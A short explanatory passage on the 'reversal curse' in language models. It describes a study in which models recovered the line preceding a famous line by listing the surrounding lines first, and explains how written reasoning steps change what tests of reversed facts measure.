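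Sometimes a model can produce that list itself. Nwadike and colleagues found that GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US national anthem, but not the line before it. They then asked for the surrounding lines in one prompt and, in a second, asked the model to pick out the preceding line from what it had written. With this method, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found the preceding line every time in 50 famous texts, including speeches and nursery rhymes. A model can recite these texts from the beginning, but an obscure fact that appeared only once in fine-tuning would be harder to retrieve.

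Written steps therefore change what a test measures. If a model first recalls that Alice's husband is Bob and then concludes that Bob's wife is Alice, it has applied the rule to a fact it has just written, much as it would to a fact in the prompt. To test whether fine-tuning stored the reverse fact, a researcher has to require an immediate answer. Allowing written steps better measures what the model can work out from everything it knows, and the strongest current models usually reason in writing before they answer.
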